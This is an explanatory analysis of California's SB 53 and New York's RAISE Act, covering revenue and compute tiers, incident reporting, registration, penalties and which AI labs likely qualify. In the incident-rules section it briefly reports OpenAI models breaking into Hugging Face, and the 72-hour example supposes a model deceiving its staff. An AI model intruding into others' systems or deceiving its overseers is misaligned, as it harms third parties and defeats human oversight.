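Some journalists saw the September round as a retreat. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

### The reasons for a revenue test

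The legislators' findings about sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and about the risks those companies may pose later, explain the compute threshold better than the two tiers. Both findings were already in the bill on 8 July, when it had no revenue test. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations may be small, but in the legislators' own terms it is not behind the frontier.

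Anthropic's letter of support has the same weakness. In it, the company praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models". That phrase describes companies below the compute threshold, but every company in the smaller tier has trained a powerful model or begun to.

The committee gave a better reason in September, when it wrote that the stricter transparency duties should fall on "better-resourced" developers. Writing a framework, assessing catastrophic risk and sending the state regular summaries all take staff, and the work doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's sales. This argument is fairly weak for now, because a company that can spend $159 million on one training run can probably afford a few compliance staff. It will get stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell tenfold, the same run would cost about $16 million, and a much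 smaller company could reach the compute threshold.

Another argument favors attaching rules to companies instead of models. Many of SB 53's heavier duties, such as protecting unreleased weights, managing internal use and giving staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, depend on how the whole company operates. Anthropic's 2025 proposal combined both approaches. It identified frontier developers by a mix of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, of which California kept only computing power and revenue.

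### The unexplained figure

Neither the committee's September analysis nor the Senate's floor analysis explains why the revenue threshold moved to $500 million rather than some other figure. The industry letters that the committee quoted contain no request for a higher threshold. The figure may have come from the negotiations that Billen described, but he did not say so in the published excerpt.

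The higher revenue threshold would have mattered to Anthropic a year earlier, because its 2024 revenue fell between the July and September figures. Its 2025 revenue was far above both, so the increase did not exempt it from any requirements once the law took effect.

New York's legislators later adopted the $500 million threshold in their March 2026 amendment, and Anthropic (2026) used it in a framework proposed that June. Anthropic's version counts only revenue from AI, which would leave out a carmaker's car sales. It also covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever their revenue, and lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

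## How was New York's RAISE Act changed to match, and where does it still differ?

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had one tier and no revenue test. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The March 2026 amendment replaced that tier with SB 53's two, defined in nearly the same words. New York's duties still differ from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must also register with the state, disclose their owners and pay for their regulator.

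### Why Hochul signed a bill she wanted to change

A governor of New York can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and was not due back until January, so a veto in December would have forced the sponsors to start over. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Hochul signed the bill on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the new session. New Yorkers call the follow-up bill a chapter amendment because every signed act becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

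In a passage that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes from her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection fits the December ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, because the legislators had not said how much risk was unreasonable. It does not explain the new revenue test, since a threshold of $100 million in computing costs is no vaguer than one of $500 million in revenue.

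The more likely reason for the revenue test is that Hochul wanted to match California. In her signing announcement, which EIN Presswire reposted as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she spoke of "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The amendment opens with ten legislative findings, none of which gives a reason for sorting developers by revenue or for choosing $500 million.

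The amendment has two identical versions, S. 8828 in the Senate and A. 9449 in the Assembly. The Senate passed its version 58 to 1 on 28 January 2026, the Assembly followed on 11 March, and the bill reached Hochul on 20 March, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

That was one day late, because the December act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a copy of one of its sections, gives the date as 19 March. The December rules therefore seem to have been in force for eight days, until Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. This has little practical importance, because the amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

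The two-step process caused confusion because Hochul's December announcement described the agreed changes as if they were already in the signed act. Lawyers writing over the following weeks had to choose between the signed text and the promised amendments. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's guide for AI developers, mixed the two. It described a law for companies with more than $500 million in revenue whose models cost more than $100 million to train or came from distillation, a combination that appeared in no version of the act.

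Section numbers can also mislead readers because some differ between the two versions. The rule on the act's territorial scope is section 1424 in the December text and section 1425 in the amended text.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the December text, as law firms described it, with the amended text published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
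|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, later training included |
| Developers with duties | "Large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
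| Disaster covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Risky releases | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

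Most of the amendment's changes favour developers, but it also halved the casualty threshold for a catastrophe and extended the law to smaller companies that the December text left out.

The amendments narrowed the incident rules. The December text required large developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amended act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials decided that the attack did not meet their reporting threshold. The December wording would have given New York a better argument for demanding a report.

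Some New Yorkers want to restore what the amendment removed. RAISE Act 2.0, a proposal that is not law, would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Three companies under both texts

The next table applies both texts to three hypothetical companies, none with affiliates that would add to its revenue. The rich company appears twice because how the December text applies to it depends on what it paid for chips.

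| Company | December 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million on one model above 10^26 operations | Large developer | Smaller frontier developer |
| Start-up that distilled someone else's frontier model for $6 million, using 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties |
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue that spent $130 million on one model above 10^26 operations | Large developer | Large frontier developer |
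| The same retailer, if the model cost $90 million | No duties | Large frontier developer |

A start-up that spent $150 million on computing for a model would have had the same duties as OpenAI under the December version of the act, including a yearly audit. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that buys 100 million chip-hours, or about 1.26 × 10^26 operations if each chip sustains 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second. The model meets both parts of the December definition, and the company has spent more than $100 million on frontier models. Under the amended act, the start-up has to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, but it does not need a framework or have to register.

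If the company had split the $150 million evenly between two models, it would have had no duties under the December text. Neither model would have cost more than $100 million, so neither would have been a frontier model, even if both had used more than 10^26 operations.

A small company that spent $6 million copying a leading model's abilities by distillation would have had no duties under the December definitions, even though its model passed the $5 million test and counted as a frontier model. Only large developers had duties, and a large developer must have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) and Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The company would have needed 17 such models to qualify. The Mondaq article on federal preemption is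 misleading here because it lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for being a large developer.

The test would have mattered to large labs. Suppose a lab with $800 million in revenue spends $150 million training a teacher model, keeps it private, and releases a student model distilled from it for $6 million. Under the December text, the lab would have had to test the student for unreasonable risk before releasing it. Under the amended act, the student is not a frontier model because it used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the lab can release it without a transparency report. The lab's framework must still cover its internal use of the teacher.

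Under the December text, a company's wealth did not matter, so a rich retailer that rented chips cheaply could train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million and stay outside the law. Under the amended act, the retailer becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts the run. Even if the retailer had spent $130 million, the December text would have covered it only once the model existed, because the definition applied to a company that "has trained" a frontier model.

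### What the final definitions settle

Law-firm summaries disagree about which developers are in the large tier, but section 1420(10) of the amended act resolves most of the disagreement. It defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues in excess ..." $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Affiliates' revenue therefore counts, as it does in California. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* omits affiliates, which would put a loss-making lab owned by a conglomerate in the wrong tier. The threshold is revenue over $500 million, so a company with exactly that amount stays in the smaller tier.

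In the final text of the RAISE Act, the duties to publish a basic transparency report and to report critical safety incidents fall on "a frontier developer", whatever its revenue. The Mondaq guide that mixed the two texts describes the law as applying only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, by another law firm, predicted that start-ups would probably be outside its scope. Both were written before the amendment passed and may have been based on Hochul's announcement, which mentioned only large developers.

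Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act defines "person", which could change who crosses the computing threshold. SB 53 leaves open whether two independent companies that each supply 6 × 10^25 operations to one model are frontier developers. The RAISE Act's definition includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two companies together are a person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes them a frontier developer. If each had $300 million in revenue, they would probably be a large frontier developer.

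A company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model has a somewhat safer legal position in New York than in California. The argument that the model's entire compute total counts as the company's own relies partly on the California Legislature's instruction to construe SB 53 liberally, and the New York article contains no such instruction.

### Models with a connection to New York

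The RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. The company's headquarters can be elsewhere. A lab in Texas that sells access to customers in Buffalo has deployed its model partly in New York, and all its revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, including sales in other states.

A lab that trains a model in Texas and lets only its Texas staff use it is outside the New York act, at least for that model. If one of them moves to Brooklyn and keeps using the model from home, the lab could have a harder time arguing that no part of the model's operation is in New York. Open models are harder to keep outside the act, because anyone in Albany can download and run the published weights, and the model then operates in New York even if the developer didn't want customers there.

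The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing partnership between the state, universities and companies. Under the December text, a university lost its exemption if it later transferred the intellectual property to a commercial company, but the amended act dropped that condition. If a university trains a frontier model for research and then sells it to a spin-off, the university may be exempt, and the spin-off might not count as a frontier developer because it did not train the model. The state could argue that a university that planned the sale from the start was never engaged purely in academic research.

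### Incident reports within 72 hours

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Hochul's December announcement mentions only the first trigger. Without the second, a developer could delay its report by putting off that determination.

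Suppose monitoring software flags a model's behaviour at 9 a.m. on Monday, and at 5 p.m. on Wednesday staff conclude that the model deceived them in a way that qualifies as an incident. If Monday's logs were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the evidence was insufficient until Wednesday afternoon, it is due by 5 p.m. on Saturday. To defend the later deadline, a developer needs a record of who knew what and when, which is why the National Law Review advises staff to log those times.

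New York also copied California's 24-hour alert for incidents that put lives in imminent danger, including the wording that leaves some doubt about whether the alert replaces the later report. DFS says on its website that the developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

Like California, New York can accept an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. A developer that chooses this route must send New York a copy of each federal report at the same time.

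A company covered by both laws will have to meet New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours, so New York effectively sets the deadline for labs that operate nationwide. Meeting it would be hard for a start-up with a dozen employees, although New York, like California, does not require companies to monitor their models for incidents.

### Risk summaries

As in California, large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state of a reasonable one. According to the National Law Review, DFS guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter. The first regular summary would presumably cover January to March 2027 and be due by 30 April.

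The legislators exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, but the exemption for the summaries mistakenly refers to section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover them. A court would probably follow the legislators' evident intention, since the risk summaries that section 1421 requires are already public and don't need an exemption.

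### Registration, ownership and fees

Unlike California, New York has a registration system, which applies only to the large tier. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its names, main address, New York offices, owners, and three people the state can contact.

A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, therefore does not have to name Amazon and Google, which each own about 14% of it, as it would if it were still private.

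The rule is unclear for a private lab that belongs to a listed company, because the lab meets the conditions for both lists. The 50% version makes more sense, since listed companies already disclose their major shareholders.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. A private lab that often raises money may have to refile after each round in which an investor passes 5%. Legislators did not define a material change.

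The office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. In California, outsiders have to infer a company's tier from its revenue or from whether it has published a framework. New York's list will show which companies consider themselves large, but not whether a company missing from it is below the threshold or breaking the law. The statute does not require registrants to state their revenue or training compute, although the office may ask for more information on the form.

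The public may also learn more about who owns private labs. Legislators did not extend the public-records exemption to disclosure statements, so a journalist could request the ownership lists. A developer could still try to rely on the general exemptions in New York's public records law.

Large developers, but not smaller frontier developers, also share the cost of running the system. DFS charges them "pro rata", but the legislators did not specify whether it should divide the cost equally, by revenue or in some other way. The state budget contains $10.4 million for the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report. If DFS divided that whole sum equally among five developers, each would pay $2.08 million. If it charged by revenue, a developer with 1% of the group's total revenue would pay $104,000. The choice matters most to a company with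 revenue just above $500 million, which would pay about 0.4% of its revenue under an equal split.

### Penalties

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. California penalizes the same failures but caps the penalty at $1 million for every violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also gives $1 million as New York's cap, but that cap applies only to a first violation.

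A large developer that publishes no transparency report, hides an incident and falsely claims to have tested its model could owe $3 million in California. In New York it could owe $7 million, made up of $1 million for one violation and $3 million for each of the other two. The higher penalty applies to "subsequent" violations, but the legislators did not define that word. The developer might argue that a violation is subsequent only if it happens after a court has punished an earlier one, which would reduce the New York total to $3 million.

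After giving notice and holding a hearing, the office can impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. A year's delay would cost $365,000, plus any fees the developer owes. That is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the Attorney General could probably also seek up to $1 million, because a disclosure statement is a document that the act requires a developer to transmit. According to Infobae, a state spokeswoman would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

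The daily penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the legislators never defined. Read literally, "any person" could include a cloud company hosting an unregistered developer's model. But only large frontier developers have a duty to file, so the penalty should apply only to them.

Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under the RAISE Act, as in California, and customers or injured people cannot sue anyone for breaking it. SB 53 does let a covered employee sue a smaller developer for retaliation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so an employee would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

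The Attorney General may have another way to act against a smaller lab that repeatedly ignores the duty to publish, because the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue a business over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The lab would argue, as a Californian start-up could, that legislators deliberately limited the penalties to large developers.

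### What was in place by December 2026

The AI unit that Attorney General Letitia James announced in November will enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DFS opened its registration portal on 10 November and has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027. The legal duty begins on that date, although WRFA reported in September that developers would have to register and follow the rules "come November".

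The legislators suggested three extra requirements the office could consider when it writes rules: information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and frameworks sent to the office. They did not limit the rulemaking power to the large tier, so the office could require smaller developers to report more.

The power to demand frameworks could matter to the state's new testing centre at Binghamton University. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. For now the act requires large developers to publish their frameworks but not to file them, and published frameworks may contain redactions, though a rule could let the office ask for more.

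By early December 2026 the office had issued guidance, such as its directions on quarterly deadlines, but it does not appear to have adopted any regulation. New York agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments for at least 60 days before adopting it. Unless the office uses an emergency procedure, large developers will begin 2027 with only the statute and the guidance on the DFS website to follow.

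## Which labs fall on each side?

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are almost certainly large frontier developers. No company is clearly in the smaller tier, which may be empty. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and several Chinese groups have enough revenue for the large tier, so the only doubt is whether they have begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

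There is no official list yet of which labs fall into each tier. SB 53 does not require any California agency to name the companies it covers, and none appears to have done so. New York must publish its list of registered large developers from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Infobae names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by then. Smaller frontier developers will not be on the list, so there will still be no official record of who they are.

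Outsiders have to rely on company statements, press reports and estimates to judge which tier a company is in. Revenue from 2025 determines a company's tier in 2026, and revenue from 2026 will determine it in both states from 1 January 2027.

### The five clear cases

Public estimates of training compute point to only two of the five. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, a 2025 explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, counts three models above the compute threshold, from "AI giants like OpenAI and xAI". These are presumably GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4, which appear on its chart of Epoch AI's estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reported that outside analysts put only a few models over the threshold. Shen and Lim are less reliable on the law. They give a maximum fine of $10 million and say the Attorney General can redefine who is covered, but both provisions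 come from an earlier draft.

The 2025 count included no model from Google, Anthropic or Meta. Meta may actually have been below the threshold at the time. Its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, used 288 billion parameters for each token, according to Meta, so it would have needed about 58 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models on 22 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Outsiders mostly lacked the figures to make a good estimate for Google and Anthropic.

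Spending is better evidence for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $159 million, or 1.6% of that quarter's spending. Much of Anthropic's spending pays for serving customers and running experiments, but the company has very likely spent that small a share on a single model.

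Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names the same five companies as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. Epoch warns that its estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain, and that it started with American companies because it knows them best. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies, but this doesn't affect their legal status because both laws apply based on the computing a developer uses, regardless of who owns the hardware.

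OpenAI and Anthropic pass the revenue test easily, even on unfavourable assumptions. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI books only its own share of sales made through cloud companies, while Anthropic books the full price. Excluding all cloud sales would cut Anthropic's 2025 revenue from $4.585 billion to about $2.4 billion, still nearly five times the threshold. Press figures for Anthropic were also accurate. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in December 2025 that the company's "optimistic" projection for the year was $4.5 billion, within 2% of the official figure.

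SpaceXAI is the only one of the five labs whose own sales leave its tier in doubt. As xAI, it reached about $500 million in annualised revenue during 2025, according to Epoch estimates republished by Voronoi. That figure projects a full year's revenue from a shorter period, so xAI on its own probably booked less than $500 million in 2025 and would have started 2026 in the smaller tier.

Counting its affiliates' revenue changes xAI's classification. In March 2025 xAI bought the social network X, whose annual revenue press estimates put at more than $2 billion. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellite internet counts too. The two companies were already affiliates before that purchase because they were under Elon Musk's common control. xAI has therefore been a large frontier developer since SB 53 took effect.

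### What the published frameworks prove

Companies come closest to publicly acknowledging that they are large frontier developers when they publish a frontier AI framework on their websites. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for SB 53. It also has an older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project accused it of violating. Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta and xAI have also published frameworks.

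Because New York copied California's ten required topics, a developer can use one document for both states.

However, many companies published frameworks before any law required them to. New York's legislators wrote in the amended act's opening findings that the major developers had already made such documents an industry best practice (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework, including Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese lab Zhipu. A framework from one of these companies therefore doesn't show that the company has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

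### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Each of these companies takes in well over $100 billion a year, far more than the revenue threshold. They also have enough chips to train large models. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it started with seven companies it knew had the hardware for large-scale training, including Microsoft and Nvidia. But having enough chips does not make a company a frontier developer, and much of this hardware runs other companies' models.

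Microsoft said it trained MAI-1-preview, released in August 2025, on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 35% utilisation, those chips would need about 223 days to perform 10^26 operations. Microsoft did not say how long the run lasted, but seven months would be unusually long, so the training probably used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Nvidia, known mainly for selling chips, also trains open models. In December 2025 it announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 500 billion parameters, with up to 50 billion active per token. To cross the compute threshold in its original training run, the model would need about 333 trillion tokens, several times more than any open developer has reported using. Amazon does not disclose the size of its Nova models, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

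Microsoft also owns a large minority stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic, but neither stake makes the investor a frontier developer.

New York's list should be particularly informative about these three companies. They already have published frameworks, so a new one would tell outsiders little. But if Microsoft registers, for example, that would imply it has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold.

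| Developer | Evidence on compute | 2025 revenue | Affiliates | Likely tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 above the line (estimate) | $13.07 billion (press report) | Make no difference | Large | High |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion of compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 (estimate) | $4.585 billion (company statement) | Make no difference | Large | High |
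| Google | One of the five largest users of AI computing (estimate) | Over $100 billion (company statement) | Parent company Alphabet | Large | High |
| Meta | One of the five largest users; Llama 4 Behemoth probably below the line (estimates) | Over $100 billion (company statement) | Make no difference | Large | High |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Run rate of about $500 million for xAI alone (estimate) | SpaceX and X put it well above the line | Large | High |
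| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview probably below the line (estimate from a company statement) | Over $100 billion (company statement) | Make no difference | Large if it starts a qualifying run | Medium |
| Amazon | Size of Nova models undisclosed | Over $100 billion (company statement) | Make no difference | Large if it starts a qualifying run | Low |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra probably below the line (estimate from a company statement) | Over $100 billion (company statement) | Make no difference | Large if it starts a qualifying run | Medium |

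In the table, confidence refers to the company's status in December 2026. Confidence is low for Amazon because it could already have crossed the threshold without the public knowing.

### Candidates for the smaller tier

Few companies can fall into the smaller tier, because most labs with low sales also train much smaller models.

Mistral, the leading French lab, said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as the H100. At 35% utilisation, those chips would need about three years to reach 10^26 operations.

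Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells mainly to businesses, released a model called Command A in 2025 with 111 billion parameters. Its training would have crossed the compute threshold only after about 150 trillion tokens. Unless Mistral or Cohere has since begun a far larger training run, neither is a frontier developer or has any duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Their revenue was probably below the threshold too. AIMultiple, a research firm whose figures are second-hand, lists Mistral at $400 million, Cohere at $240 million and xAI at $500 million. These are probably run rates, though AIMultiple doesn't label them that way, because its $7 billion figure for Anthropic matches that company's run rate in late 2025, when its booked revenue for the year was only $4.585 billion. If so, the other three companies booked less than the listed amounts in 2025. Mistral's sales could still pass $500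 million in 2026, which would put it straight into the large tier if it began a qualifying training run in 2027.

The better candidates are start-ups that have raised billions of dollars and sell little or nothing:

- **Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started this lab in 2024. He said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, according to press reports.
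- **Thinking Machines Lab.** Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised about $2 billion that summer. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open models.
- **Reflection AI.** Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded this lab. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 to train open models at the frontier and said it had built the software to do so at that scale.

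Two billion dollars would pay for about 12 runs of 10^26 operations at $159 million each, although much of the money has to go to staff and experiments. Any of these labs could afford to cross the compute threshold, but none is confirmed to have started a qualifying run.

The public would normally learn of such a run only from the transparency report that comes with a release. A lab that follows Safe Superintelligence's original plan might not release anything for years, so it could be in the smaller tier without outsiders knowing.

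Investors are unlikely to move these labs into the large tier. Nvidia has invested in all five of the start-ups in the table, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought about 11% of Mistral in 2025. These are minority stakes, which would matter only if one of them gave the investor control.

| Developer | Evidence on compute | 2025 revenue | Affiliates | Likely tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
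| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 well below the line (estimate from a company statement) | Up to $400 million, probably a run rate (second-hand) | ASML and Nvidia hold minority stakes | Neither | Medium |
| Cohere | Command A well below the line (estimate from a company statement) | Up to $240 million, probably a run rate (second-hand) | Nvidia holds a minority stake | Neither | Medium |
| Safe Superintelligence | Could afford a qualifying run; none confirmed | Probably little or none, given its stated plan | Nvidia and Alphabet hold minority stakes | Smaller if it has started a run | Low |
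| Thinking Machines Lab | Could afford a qualifying run; none confirmed | Probably small, since Tinker launched in October 2025 | Nvidia holds a minority stake | Smaller if it has started a run | Low |
| Reflection AI | Plans frontier models; no qualifying run confirmed | Probably small | Nvidia holds a minority stake | Smaller if it has started a run | Low |

Three other start-ups, Perplexity (AI search), ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) and Cognition (a coding agent), have each passed $500 million in revenue, according to The Decoder, though these figures are probably also run rates. If any of them books that much in 2026 and begins to train a frontier model in 2027, it will immediately be a large frontier developer. ElevenLabs could argue, however, that a model built only to produce speech isn't a foundation model.

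The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that 34 AI start-ups have close to $80 billion in combined annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have 89% of it. The other 32 share about $8.8 billion, an average of $275 million each. Dozens of AI companies are therefore below the revenue line, and the compute line keeps them out of the smaller tier.

### Chinese developers

The best-known independent Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. They publish more about their models than American labs do, so outsiders can estimate their training compute from the number of active parameters and training tokens. The three estimates below are all far under 10^26 operations.

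| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot (January 2026) | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion, including Kimi K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5, from Zhipu (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The operation counts in the table are estimates from the companies' own figures and leave out reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning would have to use about 14 times as much computing as GLM-5's original run for that model to reach the threshold. These labs were therefore probably not frontier developers when they released these models, though all three have released newer models since.

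The same arithmetic applies to Composer 2.5, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2 used about 3 × 10^24 operations and that was 7.5% of Composer 2.5's total, as BestHub reported, the total was about 4 × 10^25. Composer 2.5 would then not be a frontier model, so training it would not have made Cursor a frontier developer, even if the original developer's computing counts towards Cursor's use. The larger model that Cursor announced with SpaceXAI, at ten times the compute, would use about 4 × 10^26 operations and be a frontier model.

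The labs' revenue is also low. Zhipu reported 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) for 2025 and MiniMax reported $79 million, according to The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say* (2026). These figures come from published accounts, as both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch estimated that every Chinese lab without a larger parent had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025.

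MiniMax's accounts also suggest that it did not train a frontier model in 2025. Fortune reported an adjusted net loss of $250 million, which, added to MiniMax's revenue, implies costs of about $330 million. One run of 10^26 operations would have cost almost half of that, leaving little for staff, experiments and serving its customers. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan, about $680 million, so it could more easily have paid for a large run, but the published figures for GLM-5 suggest that it spent the money on other things.

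Ownership could still matter if Moonshot or DeepSeek crosses the compute line. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, though later funding rounds may have reduced that share. Fortune describes Alibaba as a backer, which is weaker than control. If Alibaba did control Moonshot, crossing the compute line would put Moonshot in the large tier.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that paid for much of the lab's early work. If he controls both, the fund's fees count towards DeepSeek's revenue. High-Flyer is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders cannot easily tell which tier DeepSeek would fall into.

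The large Chinese technology groups, by contrast, already meet the revenue threshold. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi each take in tens of billions of dollars a year or more, mostly from shopping, advertising, games and phones. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act count all revenue, not just revenue from AI.

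The evidence on their compute is mixed. Alibaba said in 2025 that Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That training run would have crossed the line only if the model used at least 463 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3-Max is a mixture-of-experts model, and Kimi K2.5, another of about the same size, uses 32 billion, so Qwen3-Max was probably well below the line. Epoch knew of seven companies with enough hardware for large-scale training, and ByteDance was the only Chinese one, which makes it the most likely of the four to have crossed the line.

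Meituan, a food-delivery group with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, could also qualify. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) says Meituan has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese-made chips. If the model used all its parameters for every token, its training would reach 10^26 operations after about 10 trillion tokens. If it used 50 billion parameters per token, it would need about 333 trillion tokens.

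| Developer | Evidence on compute | 2025 revenue | Affiliates | Likely tier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 at about 3% of the line (estimate) | Below a $1 billion run rate (estimate) | High-Flyer's fees may count | Neither | Medium |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 at about 6% (estimate) | Below a $1 billion run rate (estimate) | Alibaba owns a minority stake | Neither | Medium |
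| Zhipu | GLM-5 at about 7% (estimate) | $104.8 million (company statement) | None known to change the result | Neither | Medium |
| MiniMax | Costs leave little room for a qualifying run (estimate) | $79 million (company statement) | None known to change the result | Neither | Medium |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max probably below the line (estimate) | Tens of billions or more (company statement) | Group revenue counts | Large if it starts a qualifying run | Medium |
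| ByteDance | Enough hardware for large-scale training (estimate) | Tens of billions or more (press reports) | Group revenue counts | Large if it starts a qualifying run | Low |
| Tencent and Xiaomi | No qualifying run confirmed | Tens of billions or more (company statements) | Group revenue counts | Large if they start a qualifying run | Low |

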